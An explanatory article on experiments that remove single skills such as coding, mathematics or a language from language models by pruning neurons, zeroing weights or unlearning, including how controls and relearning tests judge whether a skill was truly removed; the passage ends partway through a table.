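# Experiments that remove whole skills, such as coding or arithmetic, from language models

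## What removing a skill means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In learning to predict, it picks up abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as writing working computer code, doing sums and holding a conversation in dozens of languages. Researchers have tried to remove single abilities from a trained model while leaving the others in place. Li, Sun and Weng (2025) call this "skill unlearning" in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*.

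Researchers study skill removal partly to learn how models are organized. If a model can lose its coding ability and nothing else suffers, the machinery for coding must be at least partly separate from the rest. They also study it for safety, because some dangerous abilities are skills. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could help its users develop new cyberweapons. Ordinary safety training discourages a model from using such an ability but leaves it intact, so a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it out again. Removing the ability itself is meant to prevent this.

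Much of the research removes harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose coding because it is a common and powerful skill with excellent datasets and poses little risk in the laboratory. They expect their method to work on skills such as manipulation too. Lee and colleagues removed Korean from one small model and multiplication and division from another. It is not obvious that a result on multiplication tells us much about manipulation.

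### The parts that researchers disable

The models in these experiments are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

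Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. In "37 × 24 =", for instance, a head could carry something about the 37 to the position after the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, its output is a sum over neurons *u*:

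$$FFN(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w^{out}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w^{in}_u)$$

Here *x* is the vector from the stream and *g* is a simple non-linear function. A neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in *x*. The better *x* matches the pattern, the larger the activation *n*, and the more of the neuron's outgoing weights the block adds to the stream. Deleting a neuron removes its term from the sum.

Researchers also work at finer and coarser scales. The finest target is a single weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up the matrices. A coarser target is an expert, one of many sub-networks within a layer of a mixture-of-experts model. A router sends each token to a few of these experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studies Command A+, which has 128 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that is always on.

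Ablation means disabling a component at any of these scales, usually by setting its output or weights to zero or to an average value. Pochinkov and Schoots set a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, reasoning that zero is the natural "off" value because most neurons are inactive for most inputs. Components add their outputs to a shared stream, so the model still runs when one is missing. But an ablation can also change what the rest of the model does, because later layers take the altered stream as input and sometimes another part of the model takes over the lost work. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore prune neurons gradually, recomputing which ones matter after each step.

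### Why a skill is harder to pin down than a fact

A fact, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, is a single item. An experimenter can check whether the model still knows it by asking the question in several wordings. A skill covers an open-ended class of new cases. A model that can multiply should handle any of the 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and there is no complete list of the programs a model might be asked to write. An experimenter can therefore work only with a dataset that samples the skill.

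Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses one ability and keeps others. One dataset, the forget set, contains examples of the ability to remove, and another, the retain set, contains examples of abilities to keep. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), an experiment in training coding away, the forget set consists of programming tasks and the model's own answers to them, and the retain set is school mathematics. This pairing is deliberately hard because coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons, so a good result means more than it would if the retain set were poetry.

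The word "unlearning" comes from privacy research, where the aim is to remove the influence of particular records on a model, and the forget and retain sets together make up the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that when the target is a skill, both sets are curated examples and need not come from the training data.

This dependence on a dataset is a weakness. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method works only on an ability that some dataset captures, as do Li and colleagues of theirs. Even with such a dataset, Pochinkov and Schoots wonder whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle prompts laid out like typical coding prompts. One partial safeguard is to test on something the forget set left out. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified coding weights using ten programming languages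 other than Python, then tested the damaged model on Python.

### The usual yardsticks

Five measures turn up again and again.

- HumanEval measures Python programming, as the share of 164 problems for which the model's program passes a set of tests.
- MBPP measures basic Python programming too, on about three times as many problems.
- GSM8K measures elementary mathematics with grade-school word problems.
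- MMLU measures general knowledge with four-way multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text: a perplexity of 8 is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a small change in loss can mean a large change in perplexity. When Salomone and colleagues disabled a group of experts associated with Arabic, the loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80, which multiplied the perplexity by about six, from 8.2 to 49.

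Small changes in the benchmark scores may be noise. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method that differ by 3.7 points on HumanEval, which is only six problems and about two thirds of a standard error. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, they differ by 0.6 points.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher disables some neurons in an invented model. Its coding score falls from 60 to 6 and its general-knowledge score from 70 to 63. The relative drops are

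$$\frac{60-6}{60} = 90\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{70-63}{70} = 10\%.$$

The selectivity of the ablation is the comparison between the two losses, and the 10% loss in knowledge is its collateral loss. Li and colleagues report that, for most of their tasks, their better method lowers performance by more than 80% on the target skill and by less than 10% on other skills and MMLU. The invented model's coding loss would exceed 80%, while its knowledge loss would be right at the 10% limit.

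Other researchers calculate this differently. Pochinkov and Schoots take the difference between the two drops in accuracy, here 54 − 7 = 47 points. Kum and colleagues report the share of the original score that remains, here 10% for coding. Salomone and colleagues, who mostly measure increases in loss, require the worst side effect to be at most a third of the effect on the target. With the relative drops above, the ratio is a ninth, so the ablation passes easily. If it had also cut mathematics from 50 to 20, a drop of 60%, it would fail, but a researcher who tested only general knowledge would miss this.

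The 10% figure also slightly understates the loss if the general-knowledge test was MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%. The model's score would have fallen from 45 points above chance to 38, a drop of about 16%.

#### What a matched control could change

These calculations don't show that the disabled neurons had a special role in coding. One wrong token can ruin a program, whereas a model can often take a fair amount of damage and still answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Coding may well be among the first skills lost when a model is damaged badly enough, wherever the damage is.

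A matched control tests for this by disabling an equal amount of the model elsewhere. For example, if disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowers the coding score only from 60 to 57 and the knowledge score from 70 to 69, then the original damage came from the choice of neurons, and the conclusion holds. If the random choice instead lowers coding to 12 and knowledge to 64, coding has dropped by 80% without any targeting, and there is little evidence that the "coding neurons" are specific to coding.

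Both situations occur in real models. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), removing a random 10% of the neurons lowered scores by at most 15.86 points on any task, while removing the 10% most important to code or mathematics brought scores in those domains close to zero. This is strong evidence of specialisation. At 25%, however, random removal alone left Alibaba's Qwen3 with at most 0.61% on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of harder mathematics problems. A loss of coding ability after removing a quarter of that model's neurons would therefore not, on its own, show where coding sits.

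Matching only the number of weights removed may not make a control fair enough, since large weights tend to matter more than small ones. Kum and colleagues choose control weights from the same matrices as the weights being tested, in the same proportions and with the same spread of magnitudes. They also check for "global collapse", in which the ablation ruins the model's general language ability. A model that can no longer produce a sentence can't code either, but that doesn't show that the removed weights were specific to coding.

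#### What a relearning test could change

Even if the control shows no problem, a coding score of 6 could mean that the skill was either removed or only suppressed. A suppressed skill remains in the weights but no longer shows in the model's output. A removed skill is no easier to relearn than one the model never learned. Benchmark scores taken right after the ablation can't distinguish the two, so researchers train the model on coding examples again and measure how fast the score rises.

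Suppose the ablated model's coding score climbs to 55 after 200 steps of training on code. This doesn't show that the model had kept the skill, because the same training would also improve a model that had never seen a program. To find out, developers compare it with an oracle model, which they train from scratch on the same data minus everything that teaches the skill. If the oracle reaches only 15 after the same 200 steps, the ablation had hidden most of the model's coding ability rather than removed it. The skill was really gone if the oracle also reaches 55.

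Experimenters can sometimes test whether facts were removed without using an oracle. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models that had unlearned a set of facts received further training on 10% or 30% of them, and then recovered a substantial part of the rest. Learning one fact should not teach an unrelated one, so the recovered facts were presumably still in the models. This reasoning fails for skills, because learning a skill means getting better at cases outside the training examples.

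Oracles take a lot of compute because each requires a complete training run, and even relearning tests take enough that Pochinkov and Schoots left them out. An oracle must also never have been trained on the information it is supposed to lack. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which examines 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, finds that retraining from a pretrained network leaves that information recoverable, because the original pretraining had already put it there. It also reports that most of the 12 methods only suppress information. Copying an oracle's behaviour is not enough either. Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs were practically the same as an oracle's, and it still relearned faster. The survey *SoK* (2025) notes that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee even then.

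### Which design answers which question

Ablation can show whether a skill such as coding, arithmetic or Arabic depends on certain neurons, heads, weights or experts more than other abilities do. But ablation alone cannot show that the skill has been removed from the model, because the disabled part may be only one of several that the skill needs, and the rest may be intact.

Some researchers leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. One method from Li and colleagues monitors the activations and replaces the answer with an error message when the activations fall in a region typical of the unwanted skill. The method is designed only to suppress the skill, but it does show whether the skill's activations are distinctive enough for a filter to catch them without catching much else.

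Training a skill away changes a model's weights, potentially all of them. Researchers measure how closely the resulting model's behaviour matches that of an oracle, a model never trained on the skill. They then retrain the model on the skill to test how much of that match was superficial.

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the skill. This produces an oracle and shows how other abilities suffer without that skill. Filtering is difficult at the scale of modern training data, so some researchers try to confine the unwanted material instead. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into dedicated experts that a developer can later remove, using the removal of randomly chosen experts as a control. The design tests whether an ability stays in the experts assigned to it.

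## Pruning neurons to remove coding ability

Pochinkov and Schoots made an early attempt to remove coding ability from language models by ablation, using a method they call selective pruning. They ran it on models that are now dated: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. The largest had just under seven billion weights.

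Pochinkov and Schoots's method involves no training. They ran the intact model on two collections of text, recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each collection, and deleted the neurons whose response was most lopsided towards code. The forget set was code from GitHub in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of text that includes books, web pages and scientific papers. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they dropped the documents with a GitHub label. Some code from other sources stayed in, which probably makes the two sets look slightly harder to separate than they are.

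### Choosing the neurons

A neuron's importance to a dataset is a statistic of its activations on that dataset. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four:

- frequency, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero;
- mean absolute activation, the average size of the activation regardless of sign;
- root mean square, which gives extra weight to rare but large activations;
- standard deviation, the spread of the activations around their own average.

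The first three measure how far a neuron's activations are from zero. The fourth is based on the idea that a neuron with the same activation on every token carries no information about the text.

The measures can give different results. For example, on four tokens of code, a hypothetical neuron A has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2, while a hypothetical neuron B has an activation of 0.5 on each token.

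| Importance to code | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0 |

None of these numbers settles which neuron to delete, since B might be just as active on a newspaper article. The score therefore divides a neuron's importance to the forget set by its importance to the retain set:

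$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{forget}, n)}{I(D_{retain}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents a division by zero when a neuron is silent on the retain set. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the measure is mean absolute activation, which averages 0.04 on general text for neuron A and 0.49 for neuron B. Then

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.04 + 0.01} = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{score}(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.49 + 0.01} = 1.$$

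Selective pruning deletes neuron A long before neuron B, although the two are equally active on code. Mean absolute activation gave the most reliable results across models, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main experiments. The choice of measure hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered a lot for Galactica's.

The score doesn't account for a neuron's outgoing weights. Depending on those weights, an activation of 2 can change the residual stream a lot or barely at all, so a neuron can score highly and still have little effect. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), a later search for neurons specific to single programming languages, avoids this problem by keeping only neurons that both respond strongly and influence the model's predictions.

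### Fifty rounds of pruning

In each round, Pochinkov and Schoots run the model on a sample of about 100,000 tokens, score every remaining neuron, and remove the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. They then measure the damage and start the next round with the pruned model. After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons are left. A developer could use the resulting curve to see how much general ability the model would lose with each further loss of coding ability. The experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

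Pochinkov and Schoots also tried ranking OPT-1.3B's neurons only once, in the intact model, instead of recomputing the scores every round. At light levels of pruning, the single ranking worked slightly better, but the difference was close to noise. At heavy levels, deleting more "coding neurons" sometimes improved the model's prediction of code instead of worsening it.

### How far coding fell

The main measure is next-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. Pruning OPT-6.7B until its accuracy on code fell by 80% also reduced its accuracy on general text by about 20%. Limiting the loss on general text to 5% would limit the reduction on code to about 35%.

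Pruning therefore becomes less selective as it continues. The first 35-point drop in code accuracy came with a 5-point drop in general accuracy, a ratio of seven to one, and the next 45-point drop came with another 15-point drop, a ratio of three to one. This is what one would expect if a few neurons are used almost only for code and the rest are used for both code and prose in varying proportions, because the score picks the most code-specific neurons first.

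Perplexity followed a similar pattern, rising 64-fold on code and twofold on general text in the same model. For scale, Pochinkov and Schoots report that the smaller OPT-1.3B starts with a perplexity of about 6.5 on code and 12.5 on general text, so changes of that size would take it to roughly 420 and 25. Relative drops of 80% and 20% would take its accuracy from 70% to 14% on code and from 51% to 41% on general text. Such a model would be useless for code but would still produce prose, though noticeably worse than before.

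In all four model families, performance fell more on code than on general text at every stage of the pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots also deleted randomly chosen neurons as a baseline, which matched the targeted pruning only in the number of neurons deleted.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied the same kind of score to Mistral 7B, a somewhat newer model, and looked at the side effects in more detail. They pruned until accuracy on code had fallen by about a fifth. Accuracy on text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, fell to 86% of its original level, while accuracy on most other kinds of text stayed between 93% and 99%. The side effects were therefore mainly on text that resembles code. Among the MMLU subjects, formal logic unexpectedly dropped to 80% of its original score, further than either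 of the computer-science subjects. I would not conclude from this that code and logic share neurons, because a few answers can noticeably change the score on a single subject. Abstract algebra, for example, rose to 118%, but it has only about a hundred questions, so the rise probably amounts to a handful of answers.

Pruning can also damage a model abruptly. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Meta's Llama 2 7B, and its MMLU score fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. A second step of the same size brought MMLU to zero and perplexity above 100,000. They suspect that the second step deleted a few neurons with very large activations that interact with layer normalization, the operation that rescales the vectors between blocks. The pruning score can still select such a neuron if its activation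 is larger on the forget set. Selective pruning later failed as a baseline on newer models too.

### Feed-forward neurons against attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also treat parts of attention heads as neurons. A head computes a short vector for each position before adding to the residual stream, and they count each number in that vector as an attention neuron. To compare the two kinds of neuron, they measured how much more performance dropped on code than on general text after each of the 50 rounds of pruning, and kept the largest difference.

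| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

In OPT, feed-forward neurons separate code from other text about twice as well as attention neurons do. In Pythia, the difference is negligible. Deleting whole attention heads worked worst. On a different accuracy measure and after 20 rounds, it gave a difference of 15.1 points in OPT-1.3B, compared with 37.6 for attention neurons and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons.

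One plausible explanation is that attention heads do general work, such as fetching an earlier word, that both code and prose need. Pochinkov proposed this in a forum post on modularity before the paper, but called the hypothesis particularly likely to be wrong. Keeping the largest of 50 differences also makes every method, including random deletion, look better than it is. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, trying to keep coding ability and remove general text ability, some attention methods did worse than random deletion.

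### The puzzle of dropout

Skills were hardest to separate in Pythia, the only one of the four model families trained without dropout. This technique switches off a random share of the network at each training step, 10% in the case of OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa. Pochinkov and Schoots had not expected this result. A network that must cope with missing parts ought to spread each ability over several of them, so dropout should make a skill harder to cut out.

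Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes individual neurons more specific to a task. They cite Pona's *Superposition and Dropout* (2023), which studies superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Pona trained tiny networks to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When most features were absent from most inputs, the network without dropout represented all five. The network with dropout never represented all five, and its features lined up with single neurons. This makes sense because a feature spread over many neurons is more likely to lose one of them to dropout.

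But Pona also found the opposite effect when features were dense and differed in importance. Pona expected transformers with many layers to be more complicated. The results were clearest at a dropout rate of 40%, four times the rate used in OPT.

Later evidence points the other way. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained the same architectures with and without dropout. The BERT models trained without it were very slightly easier to edit with MEND, a method that changes single facts by adjusting weights, but the edits succeeded more than 99% of the time in both cases. A second editing method showed no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a network to store several copies of a fact, which is close to what Pochinkov and Schoots originally expected for skills.

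This result concerns facts rather than skills, so it isn't a refutation, but it comes from a better-controlled comparison. Besides dropout, OPT and Pythia differ in other ways, including their activation functions and, more importantly, their training data. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, including its GitHub code, whereas Meta left that code out of OPT's training data. Pythia may simply have learned more about programming and connected it more closely to everything else it learned. Pruning Liu and colleagues' paired Pythia models would test the effect of dropout directly. The answer matters in practice because developers of large models have mostly stopped using dropout.

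### Removing Python but keeping other code

Code and English prose look so different that it might be possible to separate them mostly by surface features such as brackets. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore tried a harder pair, with Python as the forget set and code in many programming languages as the retain set. Python was less separable from code in general than code was from the Pile.

Pochinkov's forum post quantifies this with a different summary measure. It plots accuracy on the target skill against accuracy on the wider task as pruning proceeds, and calculates separability from the area under the curve. Separability is 0% if the two accuracies fall together, and 100% if the target skill disappears before accuracy on the wider task drops at all. The separability of code from general text reached about 65–75% at best. For Python and code, it reached less than 10% in the models with 125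 million weights, where targeted pruning was almost indistinguishable from random deletion, and 25–35% in those with 6.7 billion.

The low figures are partly due to the test. The Python set is a subset of the code set, so if Python files remain in the retain set, even a perfect removal of Python would lower accuracy on that set. The difference between small and large models is harder to explain this way, since both were tested on the same data. Larger models may have enough neurons to dedicate some to Python, but two or three sizes of two old model families are weak evidence for a trend.

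*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) studies the same question in models built for programming. In one setting, switching off the neurons specific to one programming language raised perplexity on that language and had a negligible effect on the others. C# and Java were harder to isolate because they resemble several other languages. When more than 12,500 neurons were switched off, the other languages were sometimes affected more than the target. A model can thus have some neurons specific to a single language, but not many, and switching off more soon disables neurons that several languages share.

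### Predicting code and writing it

Pochinkov and Schoots measured how well their models predicted the next token in existing code, but did not test whether they could write a working program. OPT shows how different these abilities are, because its training data can have included code only incidentally, on web pages and in forum discussions. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on the models, explains that the developers used only some parts of the Pile, leaving out others that risked making training unstable. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on a later training corpus, lists the parts they used, and GitHub is not among them.

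OPT-1.3B correctly predicts 70% of tokens in code and 51% in general text, but much of code is easy to predict. The most common tokens in the Python data include spaces, line breaks, brackets and "import", which a model can predict without being able to program. OPT may therefore have had little programming skill to lose, and part of the 80% fall in the larger OPT-6.7B may reflect worse prediction of formatting and common syntax.

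There is some evidence against this deflationary reading. When Pochinkov and Schoots calculated accuracy without the 50 most common tokens, the separation between code and general text became slightly sharper, so the pruning impaired more than the prediction of punctuation. But a model could copy many of the remaining tokens, such as variable names, from a few lines earlier.

Next-token accuracy can also understate how much ability a model has lost. A model that has lost 35% of its accuracy on code may already be unable to write a working program, and a 5% drop on general text could hide larger declines in reasoning or in following instructions. In the forum post, Pochinkov similarly warns that small changes in loss can go with large changes in capability, and that the results may be worse than they look.

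Pruning may also remove only the handling of code-like text, as Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge. A finding by Pochinkov and colleagues strengthens this doubt. When they applied the score to an untrained, randomly initialized copy of Mistral, the neurons selected for different kinds of text overlapped in a pattern that partly resembled the trained model's. They interpret this as a sign that some of the structure exists before training. A simpler explanation is that code and prose consist of different tokens, which activate different neurons even in an untrained network. Either way, a high score alone doesn't prove that a neuron has learned anything about programming. The same doubt applies to the work of Kum and colleagues, who zero individual weights instead of whole neurons.

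Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesize that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to cover it up. They did not run a relearning test, however, so it is unknown whether the pruned models could quickly learn to predict code again. Their main experiments left in place every attention head and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, all of which further training on code could have used.

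## Zeroing the weights that coding depends on

Deleting a neuron removes thousands of weights, including some that may have little to do with the target skill. Kum and colleagues select individual weights instead. They score every weight in a model's layers by its importance to code, take the highest-scoring fraction, and drop any weight that is also important for general text. They call the remaining weights a capability region and set them to zero. The scoring formula and the rule for dropping weights come from two earlier projects, whose results show why the method needs both.

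### Scoring each weight

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, used the formula first. It estimates how much a model's loss on code would change if one weight became zero. Testing this directly would take billions of ablations, so the formula relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a rough prediction of what happens when the weight goes all the way to zero. The importance of a weight θ to code is

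$$I(\theta) = \sum_{d} \left| \, \theta \cdot \sum_{x \in d} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta} \, \right|$$

where *L(x)* is the loss on a piece of code *x*, and *d* runs over the programming languages in the dataset. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradients add up to −0.2 on Java and 0.1 on Rust, its score is |0.5 × −0.2| + |0.5 × 0.1| = 0.15.

This score is only an estimate. Because it uses an absolute value, a weight that makes the model worse at predicting code can score as high as one that makes it better. The formula also estimates the effect of removing each weight alone, whereas the experiments zero up to tens of millions together. High scores therefore identify candidate weights, and zeroing them tests whether coding depends on them.

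Kim and colleagues left Python out of their code dataset, as Kum and colleagues later did, so a drop in HumanEval scores after the ablation can't be due to weights that matter only for Python.

### Why the highest scores are not enough

Kim and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring weights without checking what else those weights did. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing about 200,000 weights (0.0025% of the total) cut the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 97.56 to 20.12. But the score on GSM8K, which tests math, fell proportionally more, from 76.72 to 2.35, and the score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 67.96 to 42.32.

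Zeroing 0.09% of the weights brought the model's HumanEval score to zero. The model then scored 23.57 on MMLU and 26.82 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which it picks the most plausible of four continuations. Guessing would score about 25 on both. The ablation had destroyed the model's general abilities along with its coding, and there was no control to show how much of this damage would come from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights.

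Kim and colleagues still describe the ablation as "largely preserving non-coding functionalities" in the abstract of the version published in 2026, but the numbers in the 2024 preprint don't support this. At the 0.09% ablation level, scores on the general benchmarks fell by an average of 55%, and most of the remaining score is what a model would get by guessing.

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had run into the same problem with mathematics. They ranked weights by their size multiplied by the size of the activations they act on, which requires no gradients. Zeroing the top-ranked weights destroyed mathematical ability along with every other ability they tested. They then ranked the weights again on non-mathematical text and spared those near the top of both rankings. Mathematical ability still collapsed, but the other abilities declined only about as much as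 they do under random pruning.

Kum and colleagues apply this subtraction to code. Their general text consists of Wikipedia articles in six human languages, and the capability region is

$$R = \text{top}_k(I_{code}) \setminus \text{top}_k(I_{general})$$

that is, the weights in the top fraction *k* for code that are not in the top fraction *k* for general text. At *k* = 0.5%, the region in Llama-3.1-8B has about 24 million weights, or 0.3% of the model. The top 0.5% for code alone would be about 35 million, so the subtraction spares roughly a third of them.

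### What the ablation did to three models

Kum and colleagues tested two Llama models and Mistral-7B at four values of *k* between 0.1% and 1%. At *k* = 0.5%, HumanEval scores fell to zero for all three models. The table also shows their matched control.

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
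| | coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

Zeroing the control weights lowers HumanEval scores by 2 to 6 points, while zeroing the region lowers them to zero. The loss of coding therefore depends on which weights are zeroed, not just on how many there are or how large they are. This is much stronger evidence than selective pruning gave, because the models had to write working programs and the control matched more than the number of deleted parts.

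However, zeroing the control weights does less overall damage to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised perplexity on general text by only 14%, while zeroing the region nearly doubled it. The region could therefore just contain many important weights, with coding failing first because it is a fragile skill.

The results at smaller values of *k* are hard to explain by general fragility. When *k* rose from 0.1% to 0.25% in Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval fell from 34.8 to 12.2, but perplexity stayed at about 19 and HellaSwag lost only about a point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same increase lowered HumanEval from 28.7 to 3.7, while GSM8K rose from 40.5 to 47.5 and perplexity improved from 15.48 to 13.78. Zeroing more weights can help other abilities because a larger *k* also excludes more general-purpose weights from the region, including some that were zeroed at the smaller *k*.

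### Whether "selective" is the right word

Whether the ablation removes only coding depends on the model, and mostly on what happens to its mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B lost 78% of its GSM8K score along with its coding, while the control lost only 9%. The weights that this model needs for code are also weights that it needs for mathematics, and experiments on many abilities at once find the same overlap. Calling this ablation selective would be misleading, because it removed coding and most of the model's mathematics and somewhat damaged its common sense and ordinary prose.

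Llama-3.2-3B lost only 19% of its mathematics performance. That would pass Salomone and colleagues' test, which allows a side effect up to a third as large as the effect on the target, so it seems fair to call the removal "selective".

Mistral-7B is harder to judge. It lost 41% of its mathematics score, which would fail that test, but its control lost 28%, so most of the loss may come from removing that many weights of that size anywhere in the model. The remaining difference of 7 points could be noise. Kum and colleagues ran each condition once, and the GSM8K scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. With a sample that small, the standard error of each score is over 3 points. Mistral's control also scored higher on GSM8K when the setting was 0.25% of the weights than when it was 0.1%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

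They call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Some of the bias may come from their choice of general text. The subtraction protects only weights that matter for predicting Wikipedia, which contains few worked calculations, so weights that serve both code and mathematics can still be zeroed. Adding solved mathematics problems to the general text would test this. If coding still fell to zero and GSM8K held up, the two skills would be separable. If coding survived, that would show that it depends on the weights it shares with mathematics.

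Using Wikipedia probably also makes the perplexity figures look better than they should. They come from WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the kind of text that the subtraction protects. HellaSwag is a more independent check.

As with selective pruning, the models may have lost only the ability to handle code as text. Leaving out Python doesn't rule this out, because programming languages share features such as nested brackets and variables that must keep their names. Asking the ablated models to explain an algorithm in plain English would help test this.

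### The same region in compressed and retrained models

Developers often alter a model before they deploy it, so a region that a researcher finds in the original might be useless in the deployed version. Kum and colleagues tested seven alterations on each of the three models. Three are quantization methods, which store each weight less precisely, here with 4 bits. Three more are pruning methods, which here zero 30% of the weights while trying to preserve performance. The seventh is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them.

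The researchers located the region in a reference model and zeroed the same positions in the altered one. HumanEval scores fell to zero or near zero in all 21 combinations, while the controls ended at 61% to 115% of their original scores. The smallest HumanEval drop, in Mistral-7B with LoRA, was still more than 90%.

This is not very surprising for quantization and pruning, because both aim to preserve the model's behaviour, and pruning had already zeroed at most 3.4% of the region. But it means that someone who wants to disable coding in a compressed model could use a region found in the original model.

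When Kum and colleagues repeated the search on each altered model, they found partly different weights. The second search recovered a median of about 60% of the original region, with individual cases ranging from 22% to 73%. Repeat searches on an unaltered model with different text samples recovered at least 92.7% on average, so the alterations must account for most of the difference.

In 20 of the 21 cases, zeroing the weights that both searches had selected did more damage than zeroing the weights unique to either search, even when the common weights were few. In a quantized Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing 4.2 million common weights cut the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6, whereas zeroing 6.1 million weights found only in the original region cut it to 18.9. This part of the experiment had no matched controls.

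The exception was Llama-3.1-8B after magnitude pruning, which zeroes the smallest weights. This model scored 53.0 on HumanEval before the ablation. Zeroing the weights found only by the first search lowered its score to 13.4, and zeroing those found only by the second lowered it to 6.1. The two sets share no weights, so coding in this model can't be located in either set alone. It seems to depend on many weights together, and zeroing enough of them in any of several places breaks it.

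None of these experiments tests whether coding comes back when an ablated model is retrained. In the LoRA experiment, the training came before the ablation. Kum and colleagues trained one copy of an intact model fully and another with LoRA, both on the same 500 general instructions, then found the coding region in the first copy and zeroed it in the second. More than 99% of the weights remain after such an ablation, and further training could also move the zeroed weights away from zero, so a model that scores 0 on HumanEval might still relearn coding quickly.

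### Neurons for one programming language

Zeroing a region found with ten programming languages also disabled an eleventh, so models must use much of the same region for different languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* describes a search for neurons that are specific to one language. Its score for a neuron is similar to the one for weights. It is the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, averaged over code in one language. A neuron counts as specific to Java, for instance, if it is among the highest-scoring neurons and its score on Java is at least 1.5 times its score on any of the other four languages in the study.

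The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model built for programming. The benchmark was HumanEval-X, which poses the HumanEval problems in several languages, and a problem counted as solved if one of three attempts passed the tests. Here are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B in the language whose neurons the researchers switched off, with the same number of random neurons as a control:

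| Language | Neurons | Intact | Specific neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
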